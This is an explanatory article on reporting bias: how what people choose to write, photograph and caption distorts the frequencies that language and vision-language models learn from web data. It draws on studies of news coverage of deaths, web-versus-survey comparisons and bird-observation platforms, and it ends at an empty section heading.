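# Correcting for what people choose to record when models learn the world from web data

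## What is the gap between what happens and what gets recorded?

People write about some things far more readily than others, so their writing gives a distorted count of what happened. In Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), Hannah Ritchie, Tuna Acisu and Edouard Mathieu compared fifteen causes of death in the United States in 2023 with the articles that mentioned them in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the website of Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed only 16 people in the country that year. The three outlets differ in their politics but covered much the same causes, so partisan slant cannot explain most of the skew. Murders get more coverage because each has a name and a story that readers click on,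 while deaths from heart disease are too routine to be news, at nearly 2,000 a day in the United States.

Four terms describe the gap. An *occurrence* is something that happens or is present in the world, whether or not anyone records it. A *base rate* is how common something is in a stated population, place and period. The rate depends on which population is stated; heart disease and cancer make up 56% of deaths from the fifteen causes above but roughly 43% of all American deaths that year, because the fifteen causes cover about 76% of the total. The *recording probability*, which ecologists call detection probability, is the chance that a given occurrence leaves a record in the data. *Reporting bias* is the difference between how often people record something and how often it occurs, to the extent that the difference comes from what they choose to record.

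*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) introduced the term "reporting bias" to machine learning research. A program used in the paper to extract general claims from text found the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times, but the claim that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. Photo captions show the same bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone posting a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to state that 37 people are standing behind a field.

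### What a model learns from records

Developers first train a language model on a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text that also includes captioned images if the model handles pictures. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that did come next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and the average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

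Pretraining fits a model to the distribution of records. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) separates three things that other accounts tend to conflate: the distribution of all text produced in a language, the sample of it in the corpus, and the model fitted to that sample. None of these is the distribution of events, and in Aboulalaâ's words "no term in its objective refers to the world". A model can be perfectly calibrated about the next token and still give a high probability to a false statement, because that kind of calibration only measures agreement with the corpus. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as density estimation, which means approximating the distribution a sample came from. *PretrainRL* (2026) concludes that a model fitted this way inherits the corpus's imbalance between facts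 that come up often and those that rarely do.

A model may still state some base rates correctly, because the web also contains mortality tables, and a question phrased like the heading of such a table prompts the kind of text that follows one. Developers also change the probabilities of a model's answers after pretraining, in post-training. In the standard method, as Aboulalaâ sets it out, the best solution multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with a reward derived from human feedback. This can favour accurate answers where the raters know what is accurate, but it adds no data on how often events happen.

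### From the event to the answer

Suppose forty people use an icy step safely one morning, and one man slips on it and bruises his wrist. He notices his fall, but nobody notices the forty safe trips, so nobody records them.

Next he must think the fall worth recording. Gordon and Van Durme trace this choice to two pressures on writers. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, which is why people seldom mention that a pencil was yellow or that a man had two legs. Writers also want to be interesting, which takes more than rarity. A scratch on the left arm may be less common than a pregnancy, but it usually matters too little for anyone to report. Even if the man describes his fall, he may do so at dinner or in a private message, so that no record reaches the public web.

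A crawler, the program that collects web pages, still has to find what a person publishes. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive supplies much of the text in pretraining corpora, gathers two to three billion pages in each crawl. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), its main crawl engineer says the common belief that the archive holds the whole web is "absolutely not true". Common Crawl obeys site owners who ask crawlers to stay away, and it gives priority to addresses near the core of the web's network of links. A post on a personal page with few links to it is therefore less likely to be collected than the same story in a newspaper.

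Developers then filter out most crawled pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model of that name, describes a process that began with 252.6 billion web documents. Removing spam, repetitive text, documents of unsuitable length and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. After the team weighted these by topic and quality, 3.15 billion documents contributed to the final training mix, about one in eighty of the original number. Many of the discarded documents were copies, so far less distinct content was lost than that ratio suggests. But copies count towards how often a corpus mentions something, so removing them also changes those frequencies.

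The probability that an event gets recorded is the product of its probabilities of passing each of these five steps, given that it passed the earlier ones. Modest preferences at each step therefore compound. If one kind of event is twice as likely as another to pass each step, it will have 32 times as many records per occurrence.

Two further losses happen inside the model. It may fail to learn what the corpus contains, especially facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the corpus, we should expect a model just out of pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may also learn a fact but fail to recall it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts when given the original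 passage up to the missing name or date. But they could not reliably answer ordinary questions about 25–33% of the facts unless they reasoned first.

The loss was largest for rare facts. The strongest models did only a few percentage points worse on little-read topics than on popular ones when they had the passage, but often more than 25 points worse when they did not. Topics that people seldom write about can therefore be at a disadvantage again after the model has learned them. But every fact in this experiment already had a sentence in Wikipedia, so the result applies only to the last two losses and cannot show how much was never written down.

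### The share formula

The effect of unequal recording fits in one line. Let N be the number of occurrences of a kind of event and r its recording probability. The expected number of records of that kind is N × r, and its share of all records is

share of records for kind k = (N_k × r_k) / (sum of N_j × r_j over all kinds j).

Statisticians call this a weighted distribution, which is the original distribution multiplied by a weight and divided by the average weight. Rao (1984) traced the idea to Ronald Fisher's 1934 work on how the method of finding cases affects estimates of their frequency. The same formula applies to scientific publishing. *Mixture representations and Bayesian nonparametric inference for likelihood ratio ordered distributions* (2021) notes that journals are more likely to print studies with small p-values (results that would be surprising if there were no effect).

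Dividing a kind's share of records by its share of occurrences gives its recording probability relative to the average. In the New York Times, Our World in Data found, homicide had 43 times the share of coverage that it had of deaths, so a homicide drew 43 times as many mentions as the average death in the study. (One murder can lead to many articles. In such cases r is the average number of records per occurrence and may exceed one, and the formula still holds.)

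In one hypothetical world, events of kind A happen 95 times and events of kind B happen 5 times. Each A event has a 0.01 chance of being recorded, and each B event has a 0.5 chance. The expected number of records is 0.95 for A and 2.5 for B, so B makes up 5% of the events but about 72% of the expected records. The table compares this world with a second one, in which the two kinds are equally common.

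| World | Kind | Events | Recording probability | Expected records | Share of expected records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 95 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 28% |
| First | B | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Second | A | 50 | 0.019 | 0.95 | 28% |
| Second | B | 50 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 72% |

In the first world, a model that gives B a probability of 0.72 has an average penalty of about 0.59 per record. A model that gives B its true share of events, 0.05, has an average penalty of about 2.18. Pretraining is designed to reduce this penalty, so it pushes the second model away from the correct base rate.

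### Why one set of counts is not enough

The two worlds in the table have the same expected records, so an analyst cannot tell from the records which world produced them. In statistical terms, the base rate is not identifiable, which means that no amount of this data would determine its value.

More data of the same sort does not help. If the first world were a thousand times larger, it would have 100,000 events, with about 950 records of A and 2,500 of B. Chance would have little effect on the proportions, and B would still have 72% of the records. Even if an analyst knew the total number of events, and each record stood for a separate event, the analyst could conclude only that at least 2,500 events were of kind B and at least 950 of kind A. The true share of B could be anything from 2.5% to 99%.

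Ecologists have long faced this problem. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (Fithian, Elith and colleagues, 2014) studied records of 36 eucalypt species in southeastern Australia, many of them chance sightings and museum specimens. It modelled the density of records at a place as the density of trees multiplied by the chance that someone records a tree there. It estimated that this chance fell from about 3 in 1,000 near Sydney to about 3 in 10 million in rugged country inland, a ten-thousandfold difference. The paper also proved a result that applies directly to text. If trees were twice as abundant everywhere and observers were half as likely to record each one, the records would follow exactly the same probability distribution, no matter how many records people collected.

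A common approach is to assume that everything is equally likely to be recorded, or at least that the things being compared are. Raw counts then give correct proportions. *Spatial Variation in Abundance Parameters of a Federally Threatened Groundwater Salamander* relies on a version of this assumption to compare counts along Texas creeks, but acknowledges that it often fails for amphibians. It is plainly false for web text, which mentions eyes far more often than spleens even though nearly everyone has both.

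The analyst needs information from outside the counts. The ratio between the recording probabilities is enough to recover the shares. In the first world, an occurrence of B is 50 times as likely to leave a record as an occurrence of A, so dividing B's records by 50 gives the correct proportions, 0.05 to 0.95. The comparison of deaths with news was possible because the United States counts deaths independently of newspaper coverage. Where no such count exists, repeated searches of the same places can sometimes supply the missing information. Ecologists' occupancy models are based on this idea.

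### Who writes, and what is untrue

Unrepresentative authorship is another fault of web data that is easy to confuse with reporting bias. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that open pretraining corpora often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language. Filters can add to the imbalance. Quality filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages linked from Reddit tend to favor text from wealthy, educated, urban areas, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

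A corpus could have either fault without the other. A representative panel of writers would still hardly ever mention their spleens. A village newsletter that reported every death in the village would have no reporting bias about those deaths, but it would still be a poor guide to the country. Some evidence suggests that a wider range of authors does not make up for what writers usually omit. When Kamath and colleagues tested models whose training data included captions translated from other languages, the models did no better at counting objects or telling left from right, details that captions tend to leave out. Raw counts combine the two faults, though, because the probability that an event is recorded is an average over the people who might have written about it.

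The other fault is the false positive, a record of something that did not occur, whether through error, fiction or invention. The program that Gordon and Van Durme used extracted the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times, and the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth 126 times. The second claim has no true occurrences, so the share formula predicts no records of it, whatever its recording probability. The formula needs a separate term for false records, added to N × r. Dividing the 126 records by the recording probability would not correct the error either, because the result would still be above zero.

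Fact-checking does not correct reporting bias. Every sentence in the worked example's corpus is true, so a search for false sentences would remove nothing, and kind B would stay at 72%.

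## How far does web text depart from real frequencies?

For most subjects, nobody has an independent count of what happened, so the first measurements of reporting bias compared text with common knowledge or government statistics. Gordon and Van Durme took their text counts from a Google collection of short word sequences, based on about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. Phrases such as "my eyes" and "her eye" appeared 18.5 million times, about 390 times as often as the same phrases about spleens (47,216), though nearly everyone has both organs. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, nearly four times as often as "breathed" and more than four times as often as "hugged". "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time".

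Such counts also depend on how the analyst collects them. Gordon and Van Durme's program for extracting general claims ran on different text, including news, books, Wikipedia and blogs. It found 41,215 instances of the claim that a person may breathe and only 16,890 of the claim that a person may murder someone. This reverses the order in the web counts, partly because the program discards any claim about murder that lacks a victim. Repetition was also a poor guide to quality. When people rated 480 of the program's claims, those found twice did better than those found once, but further repetitions made little difference.

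Crashes allow a closer comparison because the US government counts them. The last column below shows Gordon and Van Durme's count of phrases such as "car crash" and "car accident" divided by the number of crashes.

| Vehicle | US crashes, 2006 | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
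| Plane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

Only the order of magnitude is meaningful here. The web pages describe crashes from many years and countries, while the crashes in the table all happened in the United States in 2006. The ratio also depends on what counts as a crash. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation Accidents by Mode* lists 1,603 air accidents for 2006, 1,515 of them in general aviation, which includes private flying. The figure of 83 must exclude nearly all of those. Dividing by 1,603 instead gives about 380 mentions per plane crash, which is roughly 900 times the number per car crash rather than 18,000 times.

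The text is badly misleading about risk. Someone who judged danger by mentions per mile travelled would correctly rank motorcycles above cars, but would think planes about 90 times as likely to crash as cars. According to the table, planes actually travel about 200 times as far as cars for each crash.

### What makes something worth writing down

Gordon and Van Durme derive more specific hypotheses from the two pressures on writers, to be informative and to be interesting. One is that writers tend to report what is surprising. A writer who mentions paying for a book does not add that he then owned it, but may well add that his crashed car was a write-off, since many crashes do less damage. Another is that even unsurprising facts can be worth reporting when they concern something people value. Reports of a forest fire cover the people killed and the homes destroyed, but seldom mention chipmunks.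 People often mention that someone has brown hair, even though it is common. The text has 594,997 mentions of brown hair and 382,989 of red, so red hair is still mentioned far more often than its real frequency would suggest.

"Won the race" appeared more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Winning is rarer than losing, but it is also more valued. Rarity does not make people more likely to record a trivial fact, like the scratch on the arm, so an analyst who knows only how rare something is cannot work out how likely people are to record it.

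What gets over-reported also depends on genre. Sports pages over-report matches compared with crimes, and a celebrity tabloid and the Wall Street Journal over-report different events. A correction estimated from newspapers may therefore be wrong for blogs. Historical records are selective too. Cyc, a large hand-written database of common-sense knowledge, once "concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous", because everyone it contained from that period was.

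The last hypothesis is that people hardly ever state some of the most basic knowledge, such as that walking involves moving one's legs or that an object cannot be in two places at once. If people never record a fact, there are no records of it to scale up, although Gordon and Van Durme suggest that other sentences may hold indirect clues to it.

They did not try to estimate how widespread the distortion is. That would have required real frequencies for the whole range of things people write about.

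### Web pages against national surveys

Metaxa-Kakavouli, Rusak and colleagues (2016), in *The Web Is Flat*, came closer to a general measurement by using surveys of the American public to estimate real frequencies. They chose 21 topics for which nationally representative figures existed, many from pollsters such as Pew and Gallup. Seven were about identity (such as religion), seven about experience (such as which smartphone people owned) and seven about opinion (such as whether marijuana should be legal). Each topic had two to six components, such as Christian, Jewish and Muslim for religion, for a total of 74.

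For each topic, a crawler started from Google's results for the topic's name. It kept a page if the page contained enough keywords from enough groups of synonyms. It then followed a link from the page with probability 0.7, and otherwise moved to a related search that Google suggested. About one page in ten qualified, and the crawler continued until it had 10,000 for the topic, or roughly 200,000 overall. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read 500 to 600 of the pages on each topic and marked which components each page covered. The researchers labelled a small sample themselves and mostly agreed with the workers. (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.78.)

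The web overrepresented rare components and underrepresented common ones. The median web share was 6.7 times the survey share for components that applied to fewer than 10% of people, 0.9 times for those between 10% and 60%, and 0.66 times for those above 60%. Heart attacks cause about 10% of cases of chest pain, but 53% of the pages about chest pain mentioned them. Although 85% of Americans watch football, only 26% of the sports pages discussed it.

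For opinions, the share of pages on each side varied even less with real frequencies. Only 15% of the public favoured human cloning and 56% favoured same-sex marriage, yet the pages on both topics split about evenly. Across all the opinion topics, a position with 30 percentage points more public support had a share of pages only about one point higher. Articles about a dispute often present both sides, which may explain much of this. On abortion, 57% of the public but only 45% of the pages were on the "pro" side.

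Metaxa-Kakavouli and colleagues call the overall pattern "novelty bias", but their method may have produced some of it. The keyword rule could favour pages that cover several components, such as a comparison of religions, and these pages make the shares more even. A survey also counts people, while the labels count what a page discusses. For example, a medical page lists heart attacks under chest pain because they are dangerous, even if they are an uncommon cause.

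The team ruled out the explanation that the flatness came from pages nobody reads. When they weighted the pages by a week of visits recorded in browser logs from August 2014, the general pattern barely changed, though some individual shares changed a lot. BlackBerry phones had 7% of owners and 29% of the pages, but only 5% when pages were weighted by visits, because old pages about a declining product had stayed online. A corpus that counts pages but ignores visits would keep that excess.

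### Correcting with one curve

If the distortion depended only on how common something is, an analyst could fit a curve to these data and run it backwards on any other topic. For the identity and experience topics, Metaxa-Kakavouli and colleagues fitted the line

online = 0.38 × offline + 14.3,

where both shares are percentages. The line accounts for 37% of the variation in the online shares (R² = 0.37). Running it backwards means subtracting 14.3 from the share of pages and dividing by 0.38. The table does this for all six religious groups and for three of the six airlines.

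| Component | Survey share (%) | Share of pages (%) | Pages ÷ survey | "Corrected" share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 78.4 | 62.0 | 0.8 | 126 |
| Atheist or agnostic | 4.0 | 14.0 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Jewish | 1.7 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −24 |
| Buddhist | 0.7 | 7.0 | 10 | −19 |
| Muslim | 0.6 | 9.0 | 15 | −14 |
| Hindu | 0.4 | 3.0 | 7.5 | −30 |
| Delta | 23.5 | 13.2 | 0.6 | −3 |
| Southwest | 23.5 | 30.1 | 1.3 | 42 |
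| JetBlue | 5.9 | 30.4 | 5.2 | 42 |

The correction gives impossible answers for every religious group, including atheism, which the line fits fairly well. For a group with 4% of the population, the line predicts 15.8% of pages, and the actual figure was 14%. But the correction divides by 0.38, which turns that 1.8-point miss into an error of nearly 5 points and makes the estimated population share negative. The same happens to any component with less than 14.3% of the pages.

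The corrected religious shares also total only 37%. If shares total 100% both in the survey and on the web, a line with a slope of 0.38 must have an intercept of 62 divided by the number of components. The intercept is therefore 31 for a topic with two components and about 10 for a topic with six. So the right line depends on how finely the analyst divides the topic, which has nothing to do with what people write.

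A more flexible curve could avoid negative shares, but it could not correct the airlines' shares. Southwest and JetBlue have almost the same share of pages, so any smooth curve will give them almost the same corrected share. In the survey, Southwest's share was four times JetBlue's. Delta matched Southwest in the survey but had less than half as many pages. The same problem appears among the religious groups. Muslims and Buddhists were about equally rare in the survey, but Muslims' share of pages was 15 times their survey share, and Buddhists' was 10 times theirs.

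It is also better to fit a new line that predicts the survey share from the share of pages, because running the original line backwards is the wrong way to predict from noisy data. In a straight-line fit, the slopes in the two directions multiply to give R², so the new slope would be 0.37 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.97. For a component with ten points more of the pages, the new line would predict about ten points more of the population. The best straight-line correction would therefore hardly stretch the differences between components, even though the web is flatter on average. Most of the error is particular to each component, so a general curve cannot remove it.

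The opinion topics are worse. Their line explains only 2% of the variation, and its slope is 0.033, so a one-point error in the share of pages becomes a 30-point error in the estimate of public opinion. For marijuana legalisation, which 62% of the pages supported, the line gives an estimate of 415% public support.

The average distortion is a useful warning that raw shares are unreliable, but correcting any particular share requires that component's recording probability.

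### Newer comparisons with web corpora

Metaxa-Kakavouli and colleagues planned to repeat the study on Common Crawl, using trained classifiers instead of paid workers. That follow-up appears not to have been published, and nobody seems to have repeated the full survey comparison on a current crawl. The numbers 6.7 and 0.66 therefore describe pages that a search-based crawler could reach about a decade ago. Filtering and deduplication since then could have raised or lowered them.

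*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to a repeat, but it covers only opinions. It compared five pretraining corpora with a survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases, with at least 1,500 respondents per case. The researchers retrieved documents on each case by keyword and had a language model score how far each document supported the court's decision, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly supportive). The corpora leaned in similar directions but differed from the public.

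They were not evenly split, however. In Dolma, one of the five, the average score for a case ranged from 1.46 to 4.87, and only 8 of the 32 cases were within half a point of neutral. This is weaker evidence than human labels, because the model's scores agreed only moderately with a human annotator's (a rank correlation of 0.68). The choice of keywords also affects which documents are included.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, also found an imbalance. They sampled at least 170,000 documents from each of four pretraining corpora and classified them with language models. Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. The true ratios may be higher, because in tests the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. They did not compare the corpora with a survey,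 so the ratios don't measure how far the text departs from public opinion. But given these ratios and Dolma's scores, it is unsafe to assume that a modern corpus gives both sides of a dispute equal space.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* that online images show women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference between them in the workforce.

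### News coverage and causes of death

The best recent measurements concern deaths. The comparison by Our World in Data covered only 2023, but *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, by Gardiner and Allan, describes a longer one. That study, Isch's *Death in the news*, covers 14 risks in the United States from 1999 to 2020, using 823,406 articles from major outlets. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. A homicide therefore drew about 100 times as much coverage as a death from heart disease.

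In the New York Times in 2023, the same ratio was above 400, according to Our World in Data. The two studies used different outlets and years, and they may have counted articles differently. Our World in Data counted an article only if it mentioned the cause several times, to exclude passing references such as those in obituaries, though including single mentions changed its results little. Both studies find a very large bias in the same direction, but using the ratio from one to correct the other would produce a fourfold error.

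News coverage is almost as poor a guide to changes in deaths. Isch found that changes in the number of deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage. In *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020) ranked underlying causes such as tobacco and poor diet by deaths and by media mentions, and found almost no correlation between the two rankings (−0.02). Tobacco was responsible for nearly 16% of American deaths in 2017 but had the fewest media mentions of any cause they studied.

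All these ratios divide total coverage by total deaths, so a little coverage of every death and heavy coverage of a few can give the same ratio. A small survey in India, *Coverage of suicide deaths in newspapers and perceptions of suicide loss survivors*, avoided this problem by starting with the deaths. Researchers conducted detailed interviews about 155 suicides and asked whether the media had covered each one. Newspapers had reported 61 of them, a recording probability of 39% (95% confidence interval 32% to 47%). Estimates for individual states ranged from 29% in Tamil Nadu to 47% in Uttar Pradesh, but with so few deaths the difference could be due to chance.

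## What do people photograph, and what do captions leave out?

Vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, learn largely from captioned photographs. People choose which scenes to photograph and what to say about them, and either choice can bias the data even when the other doesn't. For example, a camera that photographed a kitchen every minute would give a fair sample of what happens there, but its owner might caption every picture "my kitchen" and never mention how many chairs there are.

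Nobody counts the scenes that people could have photographed, so the choice of subject is hard to measure. Birds are a useful exception, because two large groups of volunteers record them under different rules.

### Two records of the same birds

People use the iNaturalist app to upload photographs, and occasionally sound recordings, of any living thing that interests them. eBird, a project of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, asks birdwatchers to list the birds they saw or heard on an outing and to state whether the list is a complete checklist, meaning that it includes every species they could identify. If a complete checklist has no heron, an analyst can infer that the observer did not detect one. A lack of herons among someone's iNaturalist photographs is only weak evidence that they saw none, because they may have seen herons without photographing them.

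*Identifying engaging bird species and traits with community science observations* (Stoudt, Goldstein and de Valpine, 2022) uses this difference to estimate what people prefer to record. A bird appears on a complete eBird checklist if it is present and the observer detects it. To appear on iNaturalist, the observer must also choose to photograph it and succeed. The number of birds, N in the share formula, is the same for both platforms, so dividing a species' share of iNaturalist records by its share of eBird records cancels N. The resulting ratio measures how readily people record the species on iNaturalist compared with eBird, up to a constant that is the same for every species.

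Stoudt and colleagues used records from the contiguous United States up to the end of 2019. They divided the country into hexagons measuring 20 km from centre to corner, and modelled how each species' share of the bird records on each platform varied across them. For each hexagon, they then subtracted the species' log odds on eBird from its log odds on iNaturalist. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The median difference across hexagons is the species' over-reporting index. An index of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means the odds of a new record being that species are twice as high on iNaturalist as on eBird. Comparing the platforms within each hexagon matters because their users favour different places.

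Of the 472 species, 52 were over-reported on iNaturalist compared with eBird and 158 were under-reported, after a correction for testing many species at once. More species may have been under-reported partly because shares must total 100%, so heavy over-reporting of a few species lowers the shares of the others. The most over-reported birds included the Indian peafowl, the wild turkey and the burrowing owl. The sanderling, the chimney swift and the American crow were among the most under-reported. The odds on iNaturalist ranged from 0.002 to roughly 45 times those on eBird.

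Stoudt and colleagues then tested which traits predicted the index in the 424 species with reliable estimates. A bird one standard deviation heavier (on a log scale) had about 36% higher odds of appearing on iNaturalist relative to eBird. The odds were about 13% higher for each additional standard deviation of colour contrast and about 12% lower for each additional standard deviation of range size, which suggests that people favour birds that are new to them. How often a species appeared on eBird checklists had no clear effect once the model included the other traits.

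A companion study found the same effect for size but not for colour. Callaghan, Poore and colleagues (2021), in *Large-bodied birds are over-represented in unstructured citizen science data*, compared 256 million eBird observations with 1.1 million from iNaturalist. For each state, they fitted a line predicting the logarithm of a species' iNaturalist count from the logarithm of its eBird count, then measured how far each species fell above or below the line. Large birds and birds that gather in flocks were over-represented on iNaturalist. Colour made no difference, and common species were, if anything, slightly over-represented. However, Stoudt and colleagues measured colour by the contrast between a bird's colours and rarity by the size of its range, while Callaghan and colleagues measured colour by brightness and distance from brown, and rarity by conservation status. An analyst predicting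 recording probabilities from traits could rely on body size, but not on colour or rarity.

Photographs do preserve much of the information about which birds are common. In Callaghan and colleagues' data, the logarithms of the two platforms' counts were strongly related (R² = 0.9). But because the counts span several orders of magnitude, the count for one species could still be several times too high or too low.

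### Why eBird is an imperfect baseline

The over-reporting index measures bias relative to eBird, so any bias that the platforms share cancels out along with N. For example, a small brown bird that stays in a thicket will be missing from both. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that both platforms may favour colourful birds, which would explain why they found no effect of colour. They also suggest that birdwatchers may record rare species on eBird more readily than a standardised survey would.

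Even a complete checklist also misses species that the observer lacks the skill to detect or identify. In *Can Observation Skills of Citizen Scientists Be Estimated Using Species Accumulation Curves?*, the best quarter of eBird observers reported every species more often than the worst quarter did, and reported uncommon species much more often. Some of the baseline's faults come from its rules. eBird does not count captive birds, which may explain part of the peafowl's high index. The analysis also counted each species only once per checklist, so a flock of a thousand sanderlings had the same weight as a single bird.

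The index cannot distinguish a bird that people find dull from one they mostly hear, as the American crow shows. The crow is large, bold and easy to photograph but still strongly under-reported, so Stoudt and colleagues conclude that difficulty of photography cannot be the only cause. Callaghan and colleagues also found crows under-represented in New York State, but point out that birdwatchers identify crows largely by ear. Someone who hears a crow can add it to an eBird checklist but has nothing to photograph.

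Other wildlife records show similar preferences, though with weaker baselines. In a study by Deitsch, Chuang and colleagues, *Quantifying How Natural History Traits Contribute to Bias in Community Science Engagement*, the orb-weaving spider reported most often on iNaturalist was the Jorō spider, an invasive species that is unusually large and bright. *AI Naturalists Might Hold the Key to Unlocking Biodiversity Data* found that plant photographs from social media clustered around managed gardens, and warns that they may favour species with large, colourful flowers. *Passive citizen science* compared the photo-sharing site Flickr with the UK's National Biodiversity Network, which pools wildlife records. Flickr had 17,985 records of gannets and 19,248 of robins, while the network had 14,252 and 3.9 million. Gannets therefore had about 260 times as many Flickr records per network record as robins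 did. This ratio is a rough guide at best, because the network's records go back to 1800 and Flickr's only to 2004, and neither is a count of birds.

### Where pictures come from

Image collections for training models have no equivalent of eBird, but researchers can compare some of their contents with official statistics. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, studied English captions in three large collections (Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions). They chose 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and beaches, and used a language model to work out the country from any place named in the caption. A separate classifier removed pictures that did not show the subject. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions that named a place, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. The number of images from a country correlated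 strongly with the size of its economy (an average rank correlation of 0.82) but, in Re-LAION, only weakly with its population (0.26).

For eight subjects, Basu and colleagues could compare each country's share of the images in Re-LAION with its real share of the things pictured. They called a country underrepresented if its share of the images was less than two-thirds of its real share, and overrepresented if it was more than one and a half times its real share. On average, 34% of countries were underrepresented and 32% were overrepresented, but this varied by subject. For mountains, 56% of countries were underrepresented, compared with only 5% for islands.

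These figures depend on who writes the captions and whether the captions name a place, as well as on what people choose to photograph. South America's share is 1.8% in English captions and 26.4% in Spanish ones, so authorship explains much of its absence from the English data. In Re-LAION, 85% of captions about living rooms named no place, compared with 20% of captions about flags. People who photograph their own homes seldom need to say what country they live in, while travellers often name their destination. Captions that name a place may therefore come from a different mix of countries than those that do not.

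Photographers also choose different subjects in different countries. Norway has more images in Re-LAION than Mexico, but Norway's are less varied and mostly show mountains, scenic views and bridges. Captions of Mexican images more often concern police, the state and migrants. Visitors make some of these choices. *Flickr Africa* (Naggita, LaChance and Xiang, 2023) found that people from elsewhere had taken a substantial number of the Flickr photographs of African countries.

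What images show also depends on the website or crawl that supplies them. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) found that YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, contains mainly outdoor, natural and human scenes, while DataComp, which comes from Common Crawl, contains mainly static objects and synthetic images. As with newspapers and blogs, a correction estimated from one dataset may be wrong for the other.

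Pictures of people can reverse a real pattern. Guilbeault and colleagues matched Google images for 867 social categories, such as "doctor", to occupations in the US census and compared ages by industry. In production and service work, women were older than men in every census year examined, but in the images men were older. They also found that women in photographs of celebrities on the film site IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. That gap is harder to interpret because film studios may hire younger women. The census comparison is better evidence of distortion in the images, although it was possible only by industry because the census figures did not give age and gender together for each occupation.

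### Which views and which moments

Photographers prefer certain angles. In laboratory experiments, people consistently rate some views of an object as better than others, and psychologists call the best-rated one the canonical view. Mezuman and Weiss, in *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, sorted Google image results by hand for the 12 objects in a classic experiment, using 100 to 400 pictures of each. For 11 of them, the most common view online was the canonical one or its mirror image. The exception was the horse, whose most common view had the second-best rating.

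Mezuman and Weiss then used a partly automatic method to find the most common views of hundreds of other things in photographs. These often differed from the views people see most in daily life. People usually see dogs from above, but many photographs show them from a dog's height. Pedestrians see cars from the side and drivers see them from behind, but the typical photograph shows them from an angle near the front. These contrasts are plausible, but they rest on everyday experience because nobody measured how often people see each view. If they hold, even a collection with the right number of dogs would misrepresent how dogs usually look to a person.

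Ordinary moments are harder to find. Fouhey, Kuo and colleagues (2017), in *From Lifestyle Vlogs to Everyday Interactions*, wanted footage of people doing things like getting out of bed or opening a refrigerator. Searching for these actions by name mostly failed, because people have little reason to label a video "opening a microwave". An earlier dataset contained only 22 pictures of people using microwaves, even though its creators had searched for them. An image search for "bedroom" returned staged rooms, almost always with the bed made.

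Fouhey and colleagues collected videos in which people film their daily routines, and cut them into 114,000 clips from 10,700 uploaders. The clips include 296 of people handling a microwave, although nobody had searched for microwaves. The researchers acknowledge that the routines may be idealised, but people still perform ordinary actions, such as pouring coffee, in the usual way when making a flattering video.

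They used the clips to test a model trained on 1.8 million photographs labelled by type of scene. On pictures from the same collection as the training photographs, the right label was among the model's five top-ranked labels 85% of the time. On the everyday clips the figure was 43%, and the model often labelled kitchens as laboratories. The scenes themselves were not too hard to recognise, since human annotators agreed on what they were and the top-ranked label from a simple model trained on the clips was right 70% of the time. The first model failed because the clips didn't match its training photographs, which showed tidy rooms from a distance. Its accuracy fell from 67% to 28% as the camera got closer to the nearest object. That model is now obsolete, so the result is useful mainly as evidence about the photographs.

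The search for microwaves also shows how the two choices interact. Many videos showed people using microwaves, but searches could not find the footage because nobody had mentioned the microwave.

### What captions leave out

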